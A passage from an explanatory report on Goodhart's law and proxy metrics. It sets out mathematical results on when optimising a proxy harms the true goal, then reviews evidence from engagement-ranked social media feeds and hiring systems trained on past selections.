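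In the four-attribute example, a proxy that counts every attribute but gives the first two double weight leads to a true value of 19.0, and one that gives them ten times the weight leads to 15.5. The worst frontier state puts the whole budget into one attribute and is worth only 10, less than the 14.1 that resulted from ignoring two attributes. A proxy that includes every attribute can therefore still do worse than one that omits some, but moderate errors in the weights do little harm here.

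Cross and colleagues also consider developers who check how often the proxy agrees with people's values. In one example, two trains approach a junction with two switches, which have four possible settings between them. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A proxy that agrees on the first three but gives the crash 1.0 matches people's values in 75% of the settings, yet a system that maximises it will choose the crash. With more switches, one such error would affect a much smaller share of the settings but be just as dangerous.

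These proofs show that catastrophic proxies exist. Cross and colleagues do not address how often training would produce one, and they describe the proxy they construct in a related proof as not particularly natural.

### How rare errors can dominate

The railway proxy fails because optimisation selects the one setting that the proxy scores too highly. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same danger when errors are random. They write the metric as M = G + e, where G is the goal and e is the error, and ask what happens to the goal as people select higher and higher values of the metric.

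In the Gaussian case, the goal and the error both follow normal distributions and are independent. Let v be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal. Among the cases with the top 1% of metric scores, the average goal is

2.67 / √(1 + v)

standard deviations above the overall average. The 2.67 is the result for a perfect metric. If the error has a quarter of the goal's variance, the average is about 2.4. If it has four times the goal's variance, so that the metric is mostly noise, the average is still about 1.2. Stricter selection keeps raising it in both cases. This is the mild, regressional kind of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

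A rare but large error gives a different result. Suppose the metric is exact except for a logging fault that adds 15.8 standard deviations to the score of one reply in a thousand, at random. This error also has a quarter of the goal's variance, so the overall correlation between metric and goal is still 0.89. Choosing the top 1% of replies still gives an average of about 2.4. Choosing the top 0.1% gives about 3.0 with normal errors but 0 with the logging fault, because the fault affected almost every reply selected. Neither the overall correlation nor the result at 1% would have revealed this problem.

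El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results about the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values shrinks. Very large values are much more common in power-law distributions, which have thick tails, than in normal distributions, which have thin ones. The results below assume that the error is independent of the goal.

- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, the average goal rises and then levels off.
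- If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the average goal rises, then falls back towards what picking at random would have given.
- If both follow power laws, the thicker tail decides. When the goal has the thicker tail, the highest scores mostly belong to cases that really are exceptional, and the metric remains an excellent guide. When the error has the thicker tail, metric and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

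For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing fewer than about half of the cases could be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too strict for normal errors, and even for the logging fault. The turning point can't be found from the correlation alone, and in one of their examples with two power laws, a very accurate metric became harmful only when about one case in four million was selected.

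### Benign, weak and strong failures

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. They sort the possible outcomes of increasingly strict selection into four cases.

| Case | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The metric stays informative among the top scores and the average goal rises to its maximum | The goal has a thick tail and the error a thin one |
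| Benign | The correlation among the top scores falls to zero, but the average goal still rises to its maximum | Both are normal, and the goal varies more than the error |
| Weak | The average goal stays below its maximum | The goal has a thin tail and an independent error has a thick one |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | The error has a thick tail and is largest where the goal is low |

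The names can be confusing because El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier defined "weak" and "strong" by whether the correlation among the top scores is near zero or negative. By that definition, a bounded goal with power-law error is a strong case, even though the average value of the goal only returns to its starting level. The later definitions are more useful to a buyer, who wants to know what happens to the goal.

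For normal distributions, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal changes in proportion to

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

as the threshold on the metric rises. Here a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if low-quality cases tend to get flattering errors. They assume that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive result. If b is larger and c is below −a, the goal falls as the metric rises. In that case, however, metric and goal are already negatively correlated in ordinary records, so an audit of a random sample could reveal the problem before training. Normal distributions do not produce a metric that helps at first and harms later.

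The strong case combines a thin-tailed goal with a power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. As the threshold rises, the average goal approaches zero, and surprisingly, it does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. When the density of the error shrinks as 1/x³, raising the threshold tenfold divides the average goal by about 100, and when it shrinks as 1/x⁴, by about 1,000. Whether the cases with the most inflated scores are also the worst ones therefore matters at least as much as how thick the tails are.

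### Do the assumptions hold in practice?

Measured and unmeasured values often compete when something is obviously limited. The health programme had a limited number of places, so giving one to a patient with high costs meant refusing someone else. It is less safe to assume that a model's abilities compete, since practice on one task can improve another. Past records may also hide a conflict. Staff who close more tickets may also solve more of them overall, but this may not hold among the very fastest, whom an optimised system will come to resemble. An auditor should therefore check the relationship among the fastest staff.

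In practice, optimisation stops short of the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives three reasons: a model cannot represent every possible solution, it learns from a finite sample, and the training algorithm does not find the best solution even for that sample. Stopping short can protect true value. In the four-attribute example, a system that reaches 85% of the highest possible proxy score has a true value of 19.5. But learning from a finite sample can change what the system pursues. A model trained on photographs of insects among leaves may learn to treat the leaves as a sign of an insect.

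*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that severe failure is plausibly the default when optimisation is strong. The tail results support the first claim, at least when the errors are unknown, because the breaking point varies across them. The mathematics does not establish the second claim, because it also allows benign cases, and not knowing which case applies does not make the worst one the most likely. Developers can often measure part of the curve, as researchers have done for language models.

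Developers can also estimate how strongly they are selecting for the metric. Sending the highest-scoring of 100 replies is roughly like choosing from the top 1%, and with 1,000 replies it is roughly like choosing from the top 0.1%. Reinforcement learning is harder to express as a percentage, because the system can learn to produce replies that it almost never produced before that training.

The tails are the hardest part to know. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of which tasks have heavy tails. A random audit is a poor way to find out, because if a fault affects one reply in a thousand, a check of 100 random replies has a 90% chance of missing it. Checking the 100 highest-scoring replies out of 100,000 would find almost only faulty ones. A yes-or-no label, such as whether a ticket closed within a day, has no tail to estimate, so the auditor can measure what share of the cases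 marked as successes really were.

Even a careful audit of old records can fail if the system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen. They choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm using a metric that matches the goal except that it underestimates this tendency. The metric and the goal have a correlation of 0.8, but the version that scores highest on the metric scores 986 on the goal, while the best available version scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard this as an illustration, not as compelling evidence about real platforms.

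### A checklist of conditions

An auditor can check the conditions below before training, but they are not equally important. If the unmeasured value cannot fall far, the other conditions matter much less. If the worst cases get the most inflated scores, a good overall correlation is not very reassuring.

| What to check | Harm is more likely if | Harm is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | The measured and unmeasured values need the same time, money, space or places | Improving one tends to improve the other |
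| Waste | The current service already uses its resources well | There is obvious waste to remove first |
| Coverage | The proxy omits an important value or gives it far too little weight | It covers the important values with roughly the right weights |
| Floor | The unmeasured value can fall very low | Law, product design or staff keep it at an acceptable level |
| Cost of further gains | Each gain in the metric takes more of the unmeasured value than the last | The cost stays small up to the level the system will reach |
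| Size of errors | A few cases score far too high | Errors are small, or have a known limit |
| Location of errors | The cases that serve the goal worst get the most inflated scores | Errors are unrelated to the goal |
| Exceptional cases | Good cases differ little in true quality | The best cases are far better than the rest |
| Optimisation pressure | Developers choose among thousands of candidates or train until the metric stops rising | They choose among a few, or stop early |
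| Feedback | The system changes its users or its future data | Conditions stay close to those in the records |

On the support desk, the risk of training on closures depends on the type of ticket. A password reset takes a minute, and a customer who is still locked out will usually write again, so closures match solved problems fairly closely. Recovering lost data takes long, careful work that leaves less time for other tickets. A stock reply can close such a ticket in seconds, and some customers will give up without complaining. Counting closures therefore overrates the least helpful replies the most. The company could reasonably train on closures for password resets, but should expect harm if it does the same for lost data.

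## Recommender systems trained on clicks and watch time

Social media feeds meet many of the conditions for harm in the checklist above. Posts compete for limited attention, the system selects a handful from a large supply, and readers and posters can adapt to what it selects. Researchers outside the companies have also tested feeds in large experiments, so the theory can be compared with what happened.

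### How a feed ranker works

A recommender system picks items to show a person, and a feed ranker is a recommender that puts posts in order. It learns from engagement, the recorded activity of users on a platform, such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. When someone opens the app, a typical ranker goes through these steps:

1. Collect candidate posts, including recent ones from accounts the user follows.
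2. Predict how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of several ways.
3. Multiply each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, and add up the results.
4. Show the posts with the highest totals first.

The total for a post is therefore

score = w_like × P(like) + w_reply × P(reply) + w_watch × P(watch) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

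The weights can matter as much as the predictions. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites code that Twitter published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. The table applies that weight to two invented posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score with replies weighted 27 |
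|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| An insult aimed at the user's party | 3% | 4% | 0.07 | 1.11 |

The user is almost seven times as likely to like the photo, but the insult ranks first once the system gives replies more weight. This can happen even if every prediction is accurate. The log records that someone replied but not why, so a thank-you and an angry correction produce the same label. Someone who reads a helpful post and puts the phone away leaves hardly any record. The sum excludes the user's opinion of the post on reflection unless the company asks for it.

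Companies sometimes collect stated preferences, meaning what people say they want, through surveys about single posts and "show less" buttons. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already predict survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. However, people answer surveys far less often than they click, so engagement still dominates.

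### Metric changes at YouTube and Facebook

YouTube once relied heavily on clicks to decide which videos to recommend, and later moved to watch time. Ranking by clicks favours misleading titles and thumbnails, because viewers click before they have seen any of the video. Ranking by watch time corrects this, because disappointed viewers soon leave. But it still counts an hour of videos that kept someone up later than they intended the same as an hour of a lecture they had been looking for.

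Facebook announced in 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and gave more weight to activity such as comments. The stated aim was to promote conversation between people over passive viewing. But a count of comments also includes quarrels between relatives about an election, which fit that aim badly and may produce even more comments than friends discussing a new baby.

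Both companies replaced one recorded behaviour with another that was closer to the goal in some respects, but their rankers still had no data on whether people were glad they had spent the time.

### What Twitter's ranker amplified

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter's ranker without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranker would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. This chronological feed reflects whom people chose to follow, without ranking by predicted engagement. Participants then answered questions about every tweet from both feeds, mixed in random order.

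The table shows how the ranker's selection differed from the chronological feed, in standard deviations. Participants answered the political hostility questions only for tweets they considered political.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | | +0.24 |
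| Reader's feelings about the opposing side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets the ranker selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Hostility towards an out-group appeared in 46% of the ranker's political tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. So the ranker showed people more anger, but a lot of it came from accounts they had chosen to follow.

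The researchers had predicted that the ranker's tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, because companies test their rankers for user retention and pleasant feelings seemed likely to bring people back. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety. They slightly preferred the ranker's tweets overall, but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

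The audit compares an entire ranking system with a chronological feed, so it can't show which of the ten predictions caused the difference. It also captures each feed at only one moment, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues then reordered each person's twenty or so tweets by whether that person had said they wanted to see similar tweets. The ten highest-rated tweets contained less anger and more happiness than the ten the ranker chose, and were less partisan and hostile.

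Almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common. A feed that follows stated preferences could therefore be calmer but more one-sided. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. They suggest that political loyalty may be a more deliberate preference than racial or religious loyalty.

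The researchers also tried breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those that weren't hostile. This greatly reduced hostility towards out-groups without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The test had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement ranker, while a real platform would have far more. There may be plenty of civil tweets from opponents that people would welcome but that the test didn't include.

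### Replies conflict with people's values more than likes do

Epstein and colleagues examined more closely which kinds of engagement are poor proxies. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter), with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The researchers used a language model to label the values expressed in the posts available to each user, then estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

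They then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. The other results were as follows.

| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranker amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
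| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted content that fitted their values, but their replies had almost no relation to those values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's account of the study, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts do not support this.

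Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events. If a reply counts 27 times as much as every other event, replies would supply about two thirds of the total weight. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this leads to a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the ranker responds by showing more similar posts, and those posts attract more replies.

This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it causally. The engagement data contained 961 events from 149 people, so the reply figures may depend on only about 65 replies. The published weights also predate the data by a year. Alternatively, X may have carried more right-wing posts, as Epstein suggested to a reporter. But a second, preregistered study found the same gap between the parties, with a correlation of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

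Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study by confirming that the ranker had once favoured replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait". X had recently boosted that predictor fifteenfold for friends' posts, which he said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. His statement includes no outside test of that figure, but he agrees with the researchers about the cause.

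In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set how much they wanted each value to count and received a feed ranked accordingly. The order of the posts had no correlation with their order in the engagement feed. Ranking against participants' wishes would have produced a negative correlation, so the engagement ranking seemed more unrelated to those wishes than opposed to them.

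### Field experiments with purpose-built feeds

Audits of X have to treat its ranker as a sealed box. The social network Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds, so a team led by William Brady of Northwestern University could control the ranking itself. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment. Over the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, the team randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds:

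- an engagement feed, designed to resemble the ranking on large platforms
- a chronological feed
- a diversified feed, which gave less prominence to very frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive ones.

Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile towards political opponents. They also underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts, and the team had not expected them to misjudge social norms in that direction.

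The diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic and outraged posts compared with the engagement feed. After the election, users of the diversified feed also reported enjoying Bluesky more. People on the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more or less than people on the other two feeds.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence about the metric than the Twitter audit. But the engagement feed was an imitation, and Bluesky's users lean left. The diversified feed also changed several things at once, so it is unclear whether the benefit came mainly from fewer toxic posts or from fewer posts by the same people.

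### Toxic posts attract clicks

In ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, an economist describes experiments in which engagement and welfare diverged. The economist and three colleagues recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube in the summer of 2022. For some of these users, a browser extension hid posts and comments for six weeks if a classifier predicted that at least 20% of people would find the text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

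People who saw fewer toxic posts spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and saw and clicked on fewer advertisements. An index of all their engagement on the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. They partly offset this by spending more time on other sites, such as Reddit. The posts they wrote also became less toxic, although the extension did not hide their own posts from them.

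The drop in use could mean that people had lost something they enjoyed. To find out, the researchers showed posts of varying toxicity to 4,120 people in a survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers also asked each person how much they would want to be paid for a later task that involved reading similar posts. People who enjoy the posts should ask for less than people who dislike them.

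The answers were mixed, and only some toxic posts reduced welfare on this measure. So people sometimes click on posts that they would want extra money to read again, but not every click on a rude post is harmful, because satisfying curiosity can be worthwhile.

### The case for engagement

Economists have traditionally trusted revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, over stated preferences. People give up nothing when they answer a survey, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants, whereas reading a post takes time they could have spent on something else. People who say they want serious news and then watch football clips may be wrong about what they want.

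*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gives some support to this doubt. Participants clearly distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed should prioritise. But their answers also reflected concerns about what other people should see, so a stated preference for trustworthy news can be an opinion about what the public should read rather than a personal wish to read more of it.

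The audits also contain evidence in favour of ranking by engagement. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranker's tweets overall, and likes and reposts on X matched people's values fairly well. The 2020 election experiments, which academics ran with Facebook's parent company Meta, are a more serious problem for critics of engagement ranking.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election campaign. People spent substantially less time on both platforms. The chronological feeds contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party, did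 not change significantly. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or blocked political advertisements also did not significantly change polarisation.

Switching off engagement ranking for months did not measurably reduce political hatred, though it should have done so at least a little if the ranking were a major cause. People also used a service less when the company stopped tailoring it to their behaviour. On this view, the ranker mostly finds what people want, and its critics dislike those preferences.

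### What the null results leave open

Chronological feeds do not rank posts by the proxy metric or by the goal it stands in for. They favour whoever posts most often, and a person who follows careless sources will see more of their posts. In the election experiments, switching to a chronological feed did not reduce polarisation, but a feed that ranked posts by something closer to the goal might do better.

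The effect of a ranked feed may also depend on whether users are switched onto it or off it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one raised their engagement and shifted their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). An experiment that only switches a ranker off can therefore miss an effect the ranker has already had.

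One way this could happen, as Milli and colleagues point out, is that people tend to follow accounts a ranker has shown them, so those accounts remain in the chronological feed. The X experiment does not support the claim about hatred, however, because affective polarisation did not change there either.

Changing which posts get priority has slightly reduced polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing people less of this content warmed their feelings towards the other party by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale, and did not reduce how much they liked and shared posts.

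In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The rankings promoted material such as compassionate comments, credible news and posts likely to interest both parties. Among 9,386 users, the rankings narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees on average. That is roughly how much the gap has recently grown every two and a half years in the United States, but the effect was only 0.027 standard deviations on the researchers' polarisation index.

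Replacing the platforms' rankers reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. X's original ranker was therefore not the best possible one for time spent. At least on X, some of the conflict between engagement and other goals was avoidable, which corresponds to the "waste" in the checklist.

The alternative rankings reduced polarisation, but that is only part of the goal. They also made another part, users' reported experience, slightly worse, mainly for those who received added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or on knowledge of the news.

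### A model of inconsistent preferences

Both sides of the dispute can explain why people spend more time on a ranked feed. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have proposed a model of how the explanations differ. In their model, each user has two selves with different preferences. A reflective self decides whether to open the app, and an impulsive self can keep scrolling once it is open. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in the preprint of their audit, cite the model as a way for platforms to tell whether they are serving users' impulses without providing what users value on reflection.

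As a simplified example, suppose the first ten posts in a session are worth 3 units each to the reflective self and later posts are worth 1. The time each post takes would be worth 2 units if spent on something else. A session of ten posts then leaves the user 10 units better off. If the ranker becomes better at holding attention, the session might grow to 15 posts, which reduces the benefit to 5, and then to 19, which reduces it to 1. The user still has a reason to open the app, and the company sees the number of posts viewed almost double. At 21 posts the session leaves the user worse off, and a user who realises this may quit completely.

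Now suppose that every post is worth 3 units. A session of 19 posts is then worth 57 units, and the growth in viewing is good for everyone. The company's log of posts viewed is the same in both cases.

To tell whether longer sessions reflect what people want, a company needs to observe decisions that people make when they are not scrolling. It could let users set a daily limit in advance, or ask how much they would want to be paid to read more. If longer sessions do reflect what people want, few users should choose a limit below their current use. Return visits are also informative, but users whose longer sessions don't reflect what they want would keep returning until almost all of the benefit had gone, so a company should validate retention before relying on it.

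The price people put on reading more toxic posts is evidence of this kind, and it supports the critics for some posts but not others. The Twitter survey is weaker evidence, because people can say they don't want political tweets without giving anything up. The finding that chronological feeds reduce time on Facebook and Instagram does not help decide between the two readings, because both predict it.

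### The metric, the audience and the posters

The best evidence that engagement ranking causes harm is about what people see. In the Bluesky experiment, random assignment to an engagement feed increased outrage and made users think their network was more hostile. The Twitter audit found a similar increase on a commercial platform. Experiments have not shown that engagement ranking increases polarisation, and the evidence that it makes users worse off overall is mixed.

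The audience contributes some of the hostility. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* reports that posts about political opponents attract more engagement on Facebook and Twitter, but its correlations can't show how much of this is due to readers and how much to the ranking algorithm. People also seek out some extreme material themselves. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although critics had long suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

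Posters may respond to the metric as well. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments on a simulated platform with 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made moral and emotional political posts seem more normal than they were, and this misperception was associated with stronger intentions to write such posts. The Bluesky users did not significantly change their posting over two months. Professional posters have almost no reason to adapt to an experiment on a few thousand users, so neither result settles what happens when a platform changes the ranking for everyone.

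An audience's anger and a company's weights can also together cause the same harm. In the example at the start, the user was four times as likely to reply to the insult as to the photo under either set of weights, but the insult reached the top only when replies counted 27 times as much as likes. An auditor with access to a platform's predictions can repeat that comparison by ranking the same real posts for the same users under several sets of weights and asking the users to judge the top ten from each. Differences between the lists would come from the weights, since nothing else changes.

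## Hiring systems trained on past selections and ratings

Employers get far less feedback than social media platforms, which can see within minutes how people respond to a post. They turn down most applicants, wait months to find out how the people they hired perform, and never learn how the rest would have done. A system trained on hiring records therefore has to learn about all applicants from the few who were hired.

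### What hiring labels record and leave out

Hiring systems include CV-scoring programs, online job tests and the rankings on job sites. Many are used early in the hiring process to help recruiters decide whom to interview. Their training labels usually come from later steps in the process or from the recruiters' behaviour.

| Label | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Past hires | Who received and accepted an offer | How well they did the job |
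| Interview passes | Whether an interviewer approved | Skills the interview did not test |
| Manager ratings | A supervisor's opinion | Work the supervisor did not see, and people who left before a review |
| Tenure | How long someone stayed | The quality of their work, and whether they stayed for lack of alternatives |
| Recruiter clicks | Which profiles a recruiter opened or contacted | The reason for the click, and profiles too far down the list to be seen |
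| Time to fill | Days between opening a vacancy and filling it | Whether the new employee was any good |

Time to fill measures throughput, and it describes a vacancy rather than an applicant. It is more likely to influence which software a company buys, or which past searches the company treats as good examples, than to be used as a label for an applicant.

Manager ratings seem closest to the goal, but they can be scarce. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) had nearly 49,000 applicants in its training data and job ratings for only 296. Recruiters' choices are much more plentiful but can be hasty. Li and colleagues cite research in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each CV. A model trained on those choices learns to reproduce hurried judgements, as the radiology model described earlier did.

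### Rejected applicants have no outcome

Hiring records have the selective labels problem, since employers see job performance only for the people they hired. This problem affects testing as well as training. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the same decision process the system is supposed to improve.

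Suppose two groups of applicants, A and B, are equally productive, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Recruiters judge productivity perfectly but hire everyone above 60 from group A and only those above 80 from group B. A model's only input is the applicant's group. Its estimates depend on how the supplier handles the rejected applicants.

| Method | Estimate for group A | Estimate for group B |
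|---|---|---|
| Predict the recruiter's decision | 40% hired | 20% hired |
| Predict productivity, counting rejected applicants as zero | 32 | 18 |
| Predict productivity, leaving rejected applicants out | 80 | 90 |
| True average of all applicants | 50 | 50 |

Two of the methods make group B look worse and the third makes it look better, even though all three use the same records. The first two rows come from common shortcuts that Li and colleagues describe. One is to predict the recruiter's decision, and the other is to treat everyone the recruiter turned down as a failure.

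The reversal in the third row is a known result. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that when a hiring manager is more biased against African Americans, an algorithm trained on the resulting hires may select more of them, because only exceptional candidates passed the manager's higher bar. In the example, this happens because the recruiters acted on information the model lacks. An auditor who knows that past recruiters were biased therefore can't assume that the model is biased in the same direction.

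Inconsistent recruiters can make the records more useful. If they sometimes interview a kind of applicant they usually reject, the records include outcomes for those applicants. Without such exceptions, the records contain no evidence against the recruiters' prejudice. Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* models this and concludes that an algorithm can remove the human biases in its training data only if the human decisions were noisy enough.

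### Amazon's CV tool

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known failure in this field and one of the least documented. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported for Reuters that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. He drew on five unnamed people familiar with the project.

*Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), a summary in the trade magazine Recruiter, reports that Amazon's recruiting models learned from patterns in CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. Li and colleagues give an example in which the word "women" was penalised, as in the captain of a women's crew team. Privacy International's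 *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* adds that Amazon edited the system to treat such terms as neutral, then abandoned it by early 2017 because the company could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways.

The Reuters account does not give error rates or identify the tool's training label. The penalty could have come from biased hiring decisions or from too few women in the records. The tool may also have performed poorly overall, since Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of the report, mentions results "almost at random". The case shows why deleting a suspicious word is a weak repair, because other words on a CV can carry the same information. One case is not enough to tell how often hiring tools fail like this.

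### A model that explores

Li and colleagues had much better data, with 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Its recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their CVs, yet 90% of interviews still didn't lead to a hire. Li and colleagues therefore measured hiring yield, the share of interviewed applicants who were hired.

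They compared the recruiters with two models. Both started from the 2016–2017 records and received new outcomes after every 100 applicants in 2018–2019. The supervised model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and picked the highest. It relied on past patterns continuing to hold. The exploring model used

score = predicted chance of hire + 1.96 × exploration bonus,

where the bonus is larger for people whose characteristics are rare in the training data. For example, someone with a 25% predicted chance and 10 points for rarity would beat someone with a 30% chance and 2 points. As the company interviews more people like the first applicant, the model learns how they do and their bonus shrinks.

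| | Recruiters | Supervised model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring yield | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Black or Hispanic share of those selected | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those selected | 34% | 41% | 38% |

Both models roughly tripled the yield, but the supervised model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half. The exploring model more than doubled that share, although it had no diversity target. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, the share was 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the yield fell slightly. Adding a quota to the supervised model reduced its yield to about 10%.

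The yields for the models are estimates. Many of the people the models chose were never interviewed, so Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from similar applicants who were. The estimates would be misleading if recruiters had rejected people for good reasons that the data don't contain. To check this, the researchers compared applicants whom the company had randomly assigned to strict or lenient screeners. Those who got past strict screeners were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters do not seem to have had useful information that the data lacked.

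The study also shows that an accuracy figure can mislead. A third model, trained to imitate the recruiters, ranked an interviewed applicant above a rejected one 77% of the time. The supervised model ranked a hired interviewee above an unsuccessful one only 64% of the time. A buyer comparing those figures would prefer the model that imitates the recruiters, even though the recruiters' preferences among interviewed applicants were almost unrelated to who was hired.

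A hire is still the company's decision, so it doesn't measure how well someone works. In the small group with job ratings, both models' scores tended to rise with performance, but the sample is too selective to settle whether the scores predict good work. The models ran on old records and could learn only from people whom recruiters had also interviewed. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* offers some reassurance from a live experiment. An algorithm overrode experienced screeners' decisions about whom to interview in randomly chosen cases, and its candidates did better on nearly all measures of productivity.

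### Matches and churn on a job site

Job sites have a different problem, because they can record plenty of activity without knowing whether anyone found suitable work. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, describe an experiment on Wantedly Visit, a platform where recruiters see a list of candidates and send messages called scouts. The site had ranked candidates by

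P(match) = P(scout) × P(reply, if scouted).

This ranking gave much of the exposure to people who were already likely to match. Users with few matches were the most likely to leave, while extra matches did little to retain users who already had several.

The new ranking raised the scores of users who had recently received fewer than three scouts, if their predicted chance of a match was high enough. The boost was smaller for users who already appeared near the top of many lists. From 10 November to 8 December 2025, about 3,000 recruiters saw the old ranking and about 3,000 saw the new one.

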